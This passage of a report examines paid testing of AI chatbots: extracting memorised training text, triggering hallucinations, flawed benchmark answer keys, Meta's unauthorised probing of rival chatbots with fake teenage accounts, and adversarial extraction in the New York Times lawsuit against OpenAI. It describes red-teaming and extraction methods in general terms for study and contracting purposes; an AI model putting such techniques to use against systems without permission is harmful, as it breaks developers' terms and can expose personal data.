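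Developers have a financial reason to commission tests like these. US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed. In two US cases that developers largely won, the judges noted that the authors had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court has ruled that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it outputs can infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed.

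### Ruling out guesses

A long match with a book is convincing evidence of memorisation, but a short one may only be a good guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such guesses occur. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the open model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and, as a control, 5,000 from entries written after its training, which it couldn't have memorised.

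With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. But it also completed about 1.84% of the control passages, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one control, which contained text from before the cutoff.

Controls can also reveal a flawed method. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence can do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a subtler example in a published method that searches for short prompts that produce a chosen text. The method worked on a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorized because it was trained years earlier.

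They propose a statistical test to replace informal checks. The tester scores the suspected passage and N similar control passages in exactly the same way, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A passage that scores better than all 99 controls gets a p-value of 1%, but with only nine controls the p-value can't fall below 10%. The controls have to resemble the suspected passage in source, length and format, or the comparison means little. If a tester checks 1,000 passages with a 1% limit, about ten will pass by chance even if the model has memorised none of them.

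The researchers also distinguish memorised text from text that someone could realistically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. For only 12.3% of the book would 100,000 tries per passage give a 95% chance of producing the text word for word. Some memorised passages were so unlikely to appear that producing one at a thousand tries a second would take several times the age of the universe. A developer worried about leaks can mostly ignore those passages, but they may still matter in a lawsuit about whether the model itself contains a copy of the book.

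The choice of measure has caused a dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because the earlier paper counted any match of five words or more and compared the book with about 100 times its length in generated text. In Cooper's invented example, the phrase "two cups on the table" would count as memorised everywhere it appeared in the book, even if the model had written it only once.

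The prompts could also give away the answers. Each contained a summary about half as long as the passage, with the events in the same order. The paper removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but a close summary can still lead a model to the original wording. The paper included no controls on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90% was guesswork.

Cooper helped develop rival measures and so has a stake in the argument, but the objections are based on the paper's published method and code. Cooper accepts that the same experiments produced some genuine passages hundreds of words long, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal much more. The dispute matters outside research because people planning lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

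### What the contract has to supply

To test for extraction, a supplier needs something to compare the model's output with, as well as the safety policy and model access it needs to test for jailbreaks. For example, the shop might fine-tune its chatbot on old customer conversations and want to know whether strangers could extract them. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies this kind of leak in chatbots that carry out tasks for customers.

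The shop can give the testers the conversations as a reference corpus. It can also add marker texts, called canaries, to the training data. Each could be an invented order note with a random eight-digit code. The shop could include some notes once, some ten times and some 100 times to find out how many repetitions it takes for the chatbot to memorise them. It should keep similar notes out of the training data as controls.

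A planted code can be much shorter than 50 tokens and still be good evidence. A guess at a random eight-digit code has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so 100,000 guesses have only a 0.1% chance of including a correct one. Testers can't plant codes in the training data of a model that somebody else has already trained, so they need a corpus of text that the developer probably used, and they will miss whatever the corpus lacks.

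The shop's statement of work might include these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference text | 20,000 conversations used in training and 100 planted notes |
| Controls | 2,000 conversations from after the training and 100 similar notes that the shop left out |
| Match threshold | 50 tokens in a row, with up to five differences; for a planted note, the full code |
| Guessing | Report the match rate for the controls beside the rate for the training text |
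| Prompts | State the length of every prefix; do not count text that the prompt contained |
| Limit | 100,000 requests, with the cost of running the model stated separately |
| Personal data | Two named testers may see it; the report masks it; the testers delete their copies after the retest |

The contract needs rules for personal data because a successful test will probably reveal some. One of ChatGPT's outputs was a real person's email signature, with contact details. Testers have to check whether such details are genuine, but typing them into a search engine would pass them on to another company. The shop should decide beforehand whether testers may search for them this way, how they store the results and who tells the people affected. It should also decide whether testers must stop once they have proved a leak, since extracting a thousand more phone numbers would add little to the finding.

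Copyrighted text creates a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues kept their copy of Books3 on a university computer for research only, and published full comparisons for only two books, both out of copyright. A commercial supplier would need legal advice before downloading pirated books to use as a reference corpus.

The contract should also define training data. If the shop's chatbot looks up a customer's order in a database and shows it to the wrong person, that is a serious leak, but the model didn't memorise anything. The shop would have to fix the database's permissions, and retraining the model would not help.

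### Skills and wages

Extracting training data takes more programming than most jailbreak testing. A tester has to write scripts that send thousands of requests, handle errors and save every reply. Ahmed and colleagues sent Claude alone 1,000 requests to continue *The Hobbit*.

The tester also has to search for matches efficiently. Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can then find a passage without reading the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The index for their nine terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts, whereas the shop's 20,000 conversations would fit on a laptop.

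Statistics matters most when choosing controls and deciding what the results prove. Someone who is good at getting past refusals could still help, since commercial chatbots may refuse at first. But the people who noticed ChatGPT's strange output in August 2023 had already found the attack, and they missed its importance because they didn't check where the text came from.

Wages would probably cost far more than queries. If one tester spent 80 hours on the shop's scripts, searches and report at $80 an hour, near the top of Mercor's advertised range, their wages would be $6,400. The most expensive of the book runs listed above cost $134.87.

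### Google's bounty rules

Google's bug bounties have covered training-data extraction since at least 2023. The criteria that Google (2023) published that October required an attack to reconstruct, word for word, training examples that contained sensitive information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* included the same category but excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations that affect only the user's own session. Google's approach was therefore almost the reverse of the universal jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI.

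The 2023 criteria also call extraction "membership inference". Researchers usually use that term for the easier task of determining whether a text was in the training data. A bounty hunter who can show only that may want to ask Google whether it qualifies before writing a report.

In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty for AI products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws by then. The top base reward is $20,000, and bonuses for good reports can raise it to $30,000. The closest category to extraction is the theft of sensitive data. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $15,000 for flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 for others. That category also fits attacks on a user's emails or files, so memorised training data may not qualify.

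Google seems to pay nothing for extracting copyrighted text from its models. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google sends copyright complaints to its ordinary feedback channels. Someone who extracted three-quarters of a novel from Gemini for $2.44 would therefore probably receive no reward, while someone who extracted a few lines of private medical notes might. Copyright owners have their own reasons to pay for extraction, and The New York Times used its own prompts in its case against OpenAI.

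## Paying people to trigger hallucinations

Someone who tests a chatbot for hallucinations usually has no safeguard to get around, because the chatbot is supposed to answer the questions. A shop's chatbot, for example, is meant to tell customers how much power a kettle uses. The tester looks for questions that draw a false answer, and somebody has to check the answers. If the chatbot says the kettle uses 2,200 watts, the checker has to find the manual to confirm it.

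Suppose a tester writes 30 questions in an hour, each answer contains five factual claims, and each claim takes two minutes to look up. One hour of prompting creates five hours of checking. In Google DeepMind's STAR exercise, by contrast, grading took about as long as attacking. In medicine or law, the checker may also have to be an expert, like the specialists OpenAI recruits. Advertised pay doesn't always reflect this extra work. Mercor lists hallucinations and jailbreaks in the same job, at the same hourly rate.

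### Four prompt designs

Each of these designs gives the model a reason to produce something that sounds right:

| Design | Example for the shop's chatbot | Good answer | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Why did you recall the blue kettle in March?" (The shop never recalled it.) | There was no recall. | The shop's list of recalls |
| Obscure fact | "How long is the cord on the 2019 travel kettle?" | The right length, or "I don't know" | The manufacturer's manual |
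| Invented source | "Which magazines have tested this kettle, and in which issues?" | Real reviews, or "I can't find any" | Whether each review exists and covers that kettle |
| Long context | The tester pastes in a 200-page manual and asks which page covers use at high altitude. (No page does.) | The manual doesn't cover it. | The whole manual |

Answers to a false premise are the easiest to check because the tester made up the premise and already knows the right answer. Invented sources can take the most work to check because part of the citation may be real. The magazine may exist but not the issue, or the issue may exist but contain a review of a different kettle.

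The statement of work also has to specify how to grade "I don't know." That answer may annoy a customer who wants the length of a cord, but it isn't a hallucination. If the contract counts it as one, the shop may end up with a chatbot that guesses.

### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The largest early public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. Contestants worked for points rather than wages. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, on a platform built by Scale AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. According to the organisers' report, as quoted by OODA Loop, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days.

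Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Contestants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules, but easy to make them produce false statements.

These percentages don't show how often the chatbots were wrong. Contestants chose what to submit, and they presumably left out many conversations in which the chatbot answered correctly. If each submission came from a different conversation, they submitted about 16% of their conversations. The legal figure may be lower partly because legal errors are harder to prove. Contestants could check a sum with a calculator, but someone without legal training could easily mistake a correct legal answer for a false one.

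In a later DEF CON challenge, the organisers looked for major flaws in a language model rather than one-off jailbreaks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the grand prize for best single submission. A shop could likewise pay people to find patterns in its chatbot's hallucinations. It would learn more about what to fix from a report that the chatbot invents cord lengths for every kettle made before 2020 than from a single wrong length.

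### Clinicians and planted details

Hallucinations can do more harm in medicine, and many of them look convincing to anyone without medical training. In January 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a crowdsourced test of chatbots for military medicine. It ran the test with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that also helped organise the 2023 DEF CON challenge. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That total includes problems other than hallucinations, and calculating a failure rate would require the number of attempts.

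Omar, Sorin and colleagues avoided much of the checking by inventing the errors themselves. For a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, they wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that doesn't exist. Physicians checked the cases. If a model elaborated on the detail as though it were real, the researchers counted that as a hallucination.

The study collected 5,400 answers from six models. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The best model, GPT-4o, went from 53% to 23%. Setting randomness to zero made no significant difference. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but a buyer can reuse the design. The design tests only whether a model accepts a falsehood from the user, so a model that passes could still invent a dose for a real drug.

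### Prizes for questions that models fail

In 2024 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, offered prizes for questions that would stump the best models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting exam, which has questions from mathematics to ecology. The exam covers more than hallucinations, because a model can fail a hard question through bad reasoning as well as by inventing a fact. But the organisers still had to know the right answers, as does anyone who pays for hallucinations.

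The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Scale AI also offered contributors a chance to become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them active researchers or professors.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 13,000 questions went to expert reviewers, and 3,000 were included in the first public version. The prizes cost about $7 per attempt, or $167 per published question.

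The reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Thoroughly checking all 13,000 questions, at an hour each and $70 an hour, would have cost $910,000, almost twice the prize fund. Checking only the 3,000 published questions would have cost $210,000.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using both human reviewers and AI, it found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

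### How a wrong answer key becomes a failure

The selection rule helps explain why so many answers were wrong. If a contributor's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, so the question appears to have stumped the model and moves on to the next round.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, give an example from computer science in which a model was marked wrong if it gave the textbook answer. To write faster, some systems have a draft model propose words and a main model accept or reject them. The question was how often the main model should accept the proposals if both models are the same. In theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the original answer key put it below 1 because differences in how hardware does the arithmetic can slightly change the results.

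The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer in the key. Models fail all 50, because they are very unlikely to make the same mistake as the contributor. The number of real failures among the other 950 depends on how good the model is:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Real failures | False failures | Share of failures caused by the key |
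|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. With the best model, though, most of the "failures" are the contributors' own errors.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition, where researchers also build hard tests by keeping what models get wrong. People had rechecked the labels of 50,000 images in a popular test set and found that 11.1% were wrong. Guo then selected the 1,892 images that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. This selection kept about a fifth of all the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

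The percentages for text questions may differ, but the mechanism is the same, and it works even if nobody cheats. A contributor who sees five models reject an answer ought to wonder whether the answer is wrong, but a prize gives the contributor a reason to treat the rejection as a success.

### The organisers' reply and later corrections

The organisers had started looking for errors before FutureHouse's audit. In early 2025 they ran a bug bounty, which ended on March 21, offering to pay people who found mistakes in the questions they had paid others to write. They would reward only the first person to report each major error, and could choose to pay nothing. Anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified.

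After the audit, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. Their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may both be accurate, because expert disagreement is a different measure from conflict with published research. Even 18% is large enough to affect a comparison between two models whose scores are a few points apart.

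Others have continued to find problems:

| Check | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Organisers | Public set | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues, February 2026 | All 2,500 in the revised exam | 668 confirmed, 1,143 corrected, 689 unresolved |
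| *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, September 2026 | 99 in physics | 16 answers incorrect or physically impossible |

Researchers who wanted to study how models reason did the physics check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) adds that they later dropped another 11 questions, some because they were badly posed or contradicted themselves. The researchers reported the 16 faulty answers to the organisers.

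Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba did the largest check. Some of their 1,143 corrections changed only the written explanation, so not all of them count as wrong answers. But where the researchers corrected the question or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%.

Some of that gain may come from the method, since Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to flag doubtful questions and suggest repairs. This could have biased the corrected key towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The models had been confident in many answers that counted as wrong under the old key. A buyer could therefore start by rechecking the failures in which the model was most confident, since these are either the most serious hallucinations or the most likely mistakes in the key.

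### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google researchers took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), writing questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They too kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so they also risked collecting faulty answer keys, but they checked far more thoroughly.

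The researchers started with 315 groups of questions, each consisting of an original and four variants. For each group, four people who had not worked on the questions tried to solve the original without a calculator or the internet. The researchers dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of the four succeeded. They then audited the other 251 and, although the questions were elementary, dropped almost half of them (115) for reasons such as ambiguity, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. Removing one variant from each remaining group left 136 groups of four, or 544 questions.

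The human test took little time. The 1,260 answers would have taken about 32 hours at the median of a minute and a half each. The test also showed that people accept false premises. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They reported how often a model was right on a single try, and estimated how often it would get a whole group of four questions right if asked each one four times, with any error in those 16 tries counting as a failure.

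| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five averaged 86% on the stricter measure. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each try right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time.

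About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question without noticing a changed detail. That share might be higher in a different exam, since only three of the 136 groups tested whether a model could recognise that something hadn't happened or didn't exist. Simple maths was the easiest target at DEF CON in 2023 but is now one of the hardest. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right in 98.3% of the maths and symbol-handling groups.

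Kelly and colleagues chose questions that expose models' blind spots, so these scores don't show how often the models get everyday questions wrong. The answer key may also contain errors. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while they rarely failed the other three questions. The group had passed the audit, but the human solvers had tried only the original questions. Given Guo's results, a careful buyer would have people solve that variant too.

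### Contracts that pay per failure

Suppose the shop pays testers $50 for every chatbot answer marked wrong, and the results match the last row of the earlier table. It pays $3,450 for 69 reported failures, but 50 of them come from errors in the answer key, so it pays about $182 for each of the 19 real failures.

The shop could instead pay an independent checker $20 to examine each reported failure. If the checker catches every faulty key, the shop pays $1,380 for checks and $950 for real failures, which reduces the cost of each real failure to $123. The checker should receive the same fee whatever the verdict, and should try to answer the question before looking at the tester's key. The tester should record the right answer and its source before the chatbot sees the question, because testers may be tempted to find a reason afterwards why an answer was wrong.

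The contract also needs rules against counting failures caused by trivial misunderstandings. If the shop sells two large kettles, a tester could ask about "the large kettle" and then claim that the chatbot had described the wrong one. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a drive to collect difficult questions, told contributors that models should not fail merely because of a trivial misunderstanding, such as reading a variable called π as the number. It also ruled out questions that models failed because they had not learned the source material. A shop shouldn't copy that rule, because if its chatbot has never seen the manual for a kettle, the shop wants to know whether the chatbot admits this or makes something up.

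Paying for a single wrong answer also encourages testers to repeat a question until the chatbot gets it wrong. The shop could require testers to ask each question in 20 new conversations and pay them according to how often the error appears. It should still pay something for rare errors, because those are the errors its own tests are most likely to miss.

Variants are harder to price. In Gray Swan's contests, dozens of successful attacks could be copies of one template, but with hallucinations a change in wording matters more. Among the 12 best models in the Google exam, most groups with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong. The shop could ask for three variants of every failed question and pay once for the group, with a bonus if several fail. It would then know whether the chatbot tends to get kettle cords wrong or does so only when the question is worded one way.

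Severity should depend partly on how confidently the chatbot states the error. A customer who reads "I think the cord is about a metre, but please check the manual" is less likely to buy the wrong kettle than one who reads "The cord is one metre long". Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to label the wrong answers and found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found smaller differences but the same order.

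At a fixed price per failure, testers earn less per hour as chatbots improve. If the chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong, a tester who writes 30 an hour finds one error every 100 minutes on average, not counting the time spent checking. At $50 per failure, that is $30 an hour at most. The shop could raise the price, but that would also increase the reward for a faulty answer key. It would probably do better to pay by the hour for prompting and checking, with a modest bonus for each failure that the independent checker confirms.

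## Paid testing without the developer's permission

In most of the work described so far, the client controlled the system or had its developer's agreement. But a client can also pay people to attack someone else's chatbot without permission. Meta did this to three rival chatbots, and OpenAI has accused The New York Times of doing it to ChatGPT.

### Project Cannes

In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had used hundreds of contractors to test how other companies' chatbots respond to children. Covalen, a company that works for Meta, managed the project, which was called Cannes internally. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, the targets were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. One round of testing, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. The project was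 still active on April 21, 2026.

The contractors created accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18. They sent prompts and images, then copied the replies into spreadsheets. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors* (2026) describes one spreadsheet that listed the invented users with their Gmail and Outlook addresses and passwords.

The workers were trying to get answers that the chatbots' safeguards should block. WIRED reviewed a list of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders. At least 239, about 6%, involved sex or romance. Many prompts were written in the voice of a child in crisis, such as a girl hiding an eating disorder from her parents. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that the images included pills, knives, nooses and medical pictures.

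The false ages had a technical purpose. If a chatbot has stricter rules for minors, a tester with an adult account may never trigger them. Testers can also compare chatbots by sending them similar prompts, if someone grades all the replies by the same rule.

The number of prompts doesn't measure how often the chatbots failed. ThePrint describes one exchange in which a worker posing as a high school student asked where to get cocaine, and the chatbot refused. Google said its own checks showed that Gemini's responses followed the company's policies.

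### Meta's defence and the objections

Meta did not deny the project. It called such testing a "responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots suitable for young people, and said it does not train its models on results from testing competitors. An internal Covalen document described the work as safety benchmarking that produced data for comparing models and for compliance.

Companies do compare their products with rivals'. The Next Web cites an earlier Business Insider report that contractors working on Google's Bard compared its answers with ChatGPT's, then rewrote Bard's to match or beat them. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the Cannes prompts and objected to Meta's description. She said that a long project using fake accounts posing as children went beyond what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation, and that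 safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

Some of the workers were uneasy too. One former contractor told WIRED, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Another said colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material. A third suspected Meta was taking its rivals' data to improve its own systems.

The three companies did not know about the tests. Character.AI told WIRED that the project had violated its terms of service. Google said it had not approved the tests but could not tell from the available information whether they broke its terms, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter.

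Meta's account and its critics' account could both be true, though The Next Web argues that they can't. Meta may have used the answers to make its own chatbots safer, and may also have learned something commercially useful about which requests its rivals' chatbots refuse. The documents that WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the data.

### The New York Times and the "hired gun"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. As evidence, it attached examples of OpenAI's technology reproducing Times articles almost word for word.

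Two months later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and said that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion, which alleged that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, deceptive prompts and exploiting a bug. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not name the "hired gun" or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

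The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products. In a court filing that March, it said it could get GPT-4 to produce memorised stories by supplying their first few words or sentences, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). It complained that OpenAI was treating the detection of copying as the offence.

Supplying the start of a text is a standard way to test for memorisation, so the method was less unusual than the word "hack" suggests. The evidence would still have value even if it took tens of thousands of attempts to produce, since long word-for-word matches are very unlikely to be guesses. But the number of attempts matters a great deal for estimating how often ordinary users get Times articles from ChatGPT for free.

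### What the court has decided

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the news publishers' claims and let others continue. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his view that the publishers' many examples of outputs, together with "widely publicized" cases, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright. The examples that OpenAI had attacked helped the case continue, although at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible.

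The ruling did not settle the argument about the prompts. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running list of filings and decisions, includes no ruling that the newspaper's testing was improper. In it, OpenAI still maintains that the Times manipulated prompts to force the model to reproduce its articles, and calls this a clear misuse of its products.

Both sides have since collected much more evidence. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had wanted to search the logs itself and produce only the relevant conversations. In March another judge on the case ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid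 for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The experts on both sides also attacked OpenAI's models deliberately. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Conducted by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 word-for-word copies |
| Prompts about randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 articles, more than 68,000 outputs | No copies |
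| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's expert | 19 articles, more than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Attempts to force copying | Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |

OpenAI chose which figures to emphasise, and the tests measure different things. The search of real conversations estimates how often users receive copies. At 24 copies in 20 million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The adversarial tests are better evidence of what someone can extract from the models by trying. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so extracting parts of even 2% of them would affect roughly 120,000 articles.

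OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of the techniques in the adversarial tests. That is probably true, but OpenAI's own expert used such techniques too. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* notes that OpenAI also compares the results with an older copyright case over Google Books, which Google won even though the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of the text. Paying experts to extract as much as they can is therefore an established way to gather evidence. The publishers' experts also used GPT models not available to the public, presumably because the lawsuit gave them access that the Times's original tester lacked.

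On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide central parts of the case without a trial. OpenAI argues that training on the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The Times says the companies copied its work to build commercial substitutes. On September 3, the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

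The final written arguments were due on November 6 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). Four days earlier, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Axios expects Stein to decide in the coming months whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

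The publishers have also asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

### What permission changes

When a developer hires testers, it allows them to do things that its terms of service prohibit for other users. People accept these terms as a contract when they open an account. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing, attempts to get past safeguards, and the use of outputs to build competing models. Character.AI's terms prohibit users from misrepresenting their identity.

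The simplest penalty for breaking the terms is a ban. A tester who works for several clients could lose the access they need for all of them, along with any conversations saved only in the account. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, although it would usually have to prove a loss to recover much money.

Breaking the developer's terms is not necessarily a crime. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. A tester who types unusual prompts into an ordinary account therefore seems to face a fairly low risk of prosecution. The risk is higher if the tester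 gets a shop's chatbot to open another customer's order.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, however, and a test of whether a chatbot gives children bad advice may not count as security research. Testers outside the US also have to consider their own countries' laws, such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime.

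### Why the client's signature may not be enough

A client can give permission only for what it controls. Suppose the shop's chatbot runs on a model that it rents from a developer:

| Target | Whose permission the testers need |
|---|---|
| The shop's instructions, filters and order database | The shop's |
| The rented model | The developer's, through its terms or a separate agreement |
| A delivery company's system that the chatbot can use | The delivery company's |
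| A rival shop's chatbot | The rival's |

Even when the shop tests its own chatbot, the developer might detect hundreds of adversarial prompts from the shop's account and suspend it, leaving customers without a chatbot. The shop should check the developer's terms before the test and ask for written permission if they don't clearly allow red teaming.

If the shop hired people to attack a rival's chatbot, the contract clause "the client authorises all testing" would not bind the rival. The shop could also promise to cover the testers' legal costs and any damages, an arrangement called an indemnity. This would help the testers only if the shop had the money to pay, and it would not protect them from prosecution.

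A developer could blame several parties for the same test. The worker accepted the developer's terms and broke them, the agency gave the instructions, and the client paid for the work. The companies have more money and could be sued for inducing the worker to break a contract. But the worker's actions are the easiest to prove, especially if a spreadsheet records every account and prompt. Project Cannes exposed contractors to this risk even though Meta had commissioned the work.

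The contract between client and supplier can shift more of the risk onto the supplier. Gray Swan, for example, guaranteed to the UK government that it held every permission it needed. A small supplier should be wary of giving that guarantee when the client chooses the targets. Before any work starts, the supplier should ask to see the owner's permission, including the systems, accounts, methods and dates it covers.

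### Child abuse material

The developer's permission does not make every test legal. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the purpose, so developers can't test for it as they would for other forbidden outputs. They can compare digital fingerprints to find known abuse images in their training data without generating new ones.

Text tests can also come close to breaking the law. Two lawyers who specialise in online speech examined examples from Project Cannes for WIRED and concluded that they did not amount to soliciting child abuse material or to illegal obscenity. But a lawful prompt can still draw an unlawful reply, so a contract for tests involving minors and sex needs legal review in advance and a rule on when workers should stop and whom they should tell. Telling workers to copy every reply into a spreadsheet is dangerous, because keeping an illegal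 reply may itself be an offence.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment left the detailed conditions to later regulations, so the announcement alone did not allow anyone to begin testing. The exception is also narrow, and a freelancer or rival company could not rely on it merely by acting in good faith.

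### Proposals for a safe harbour

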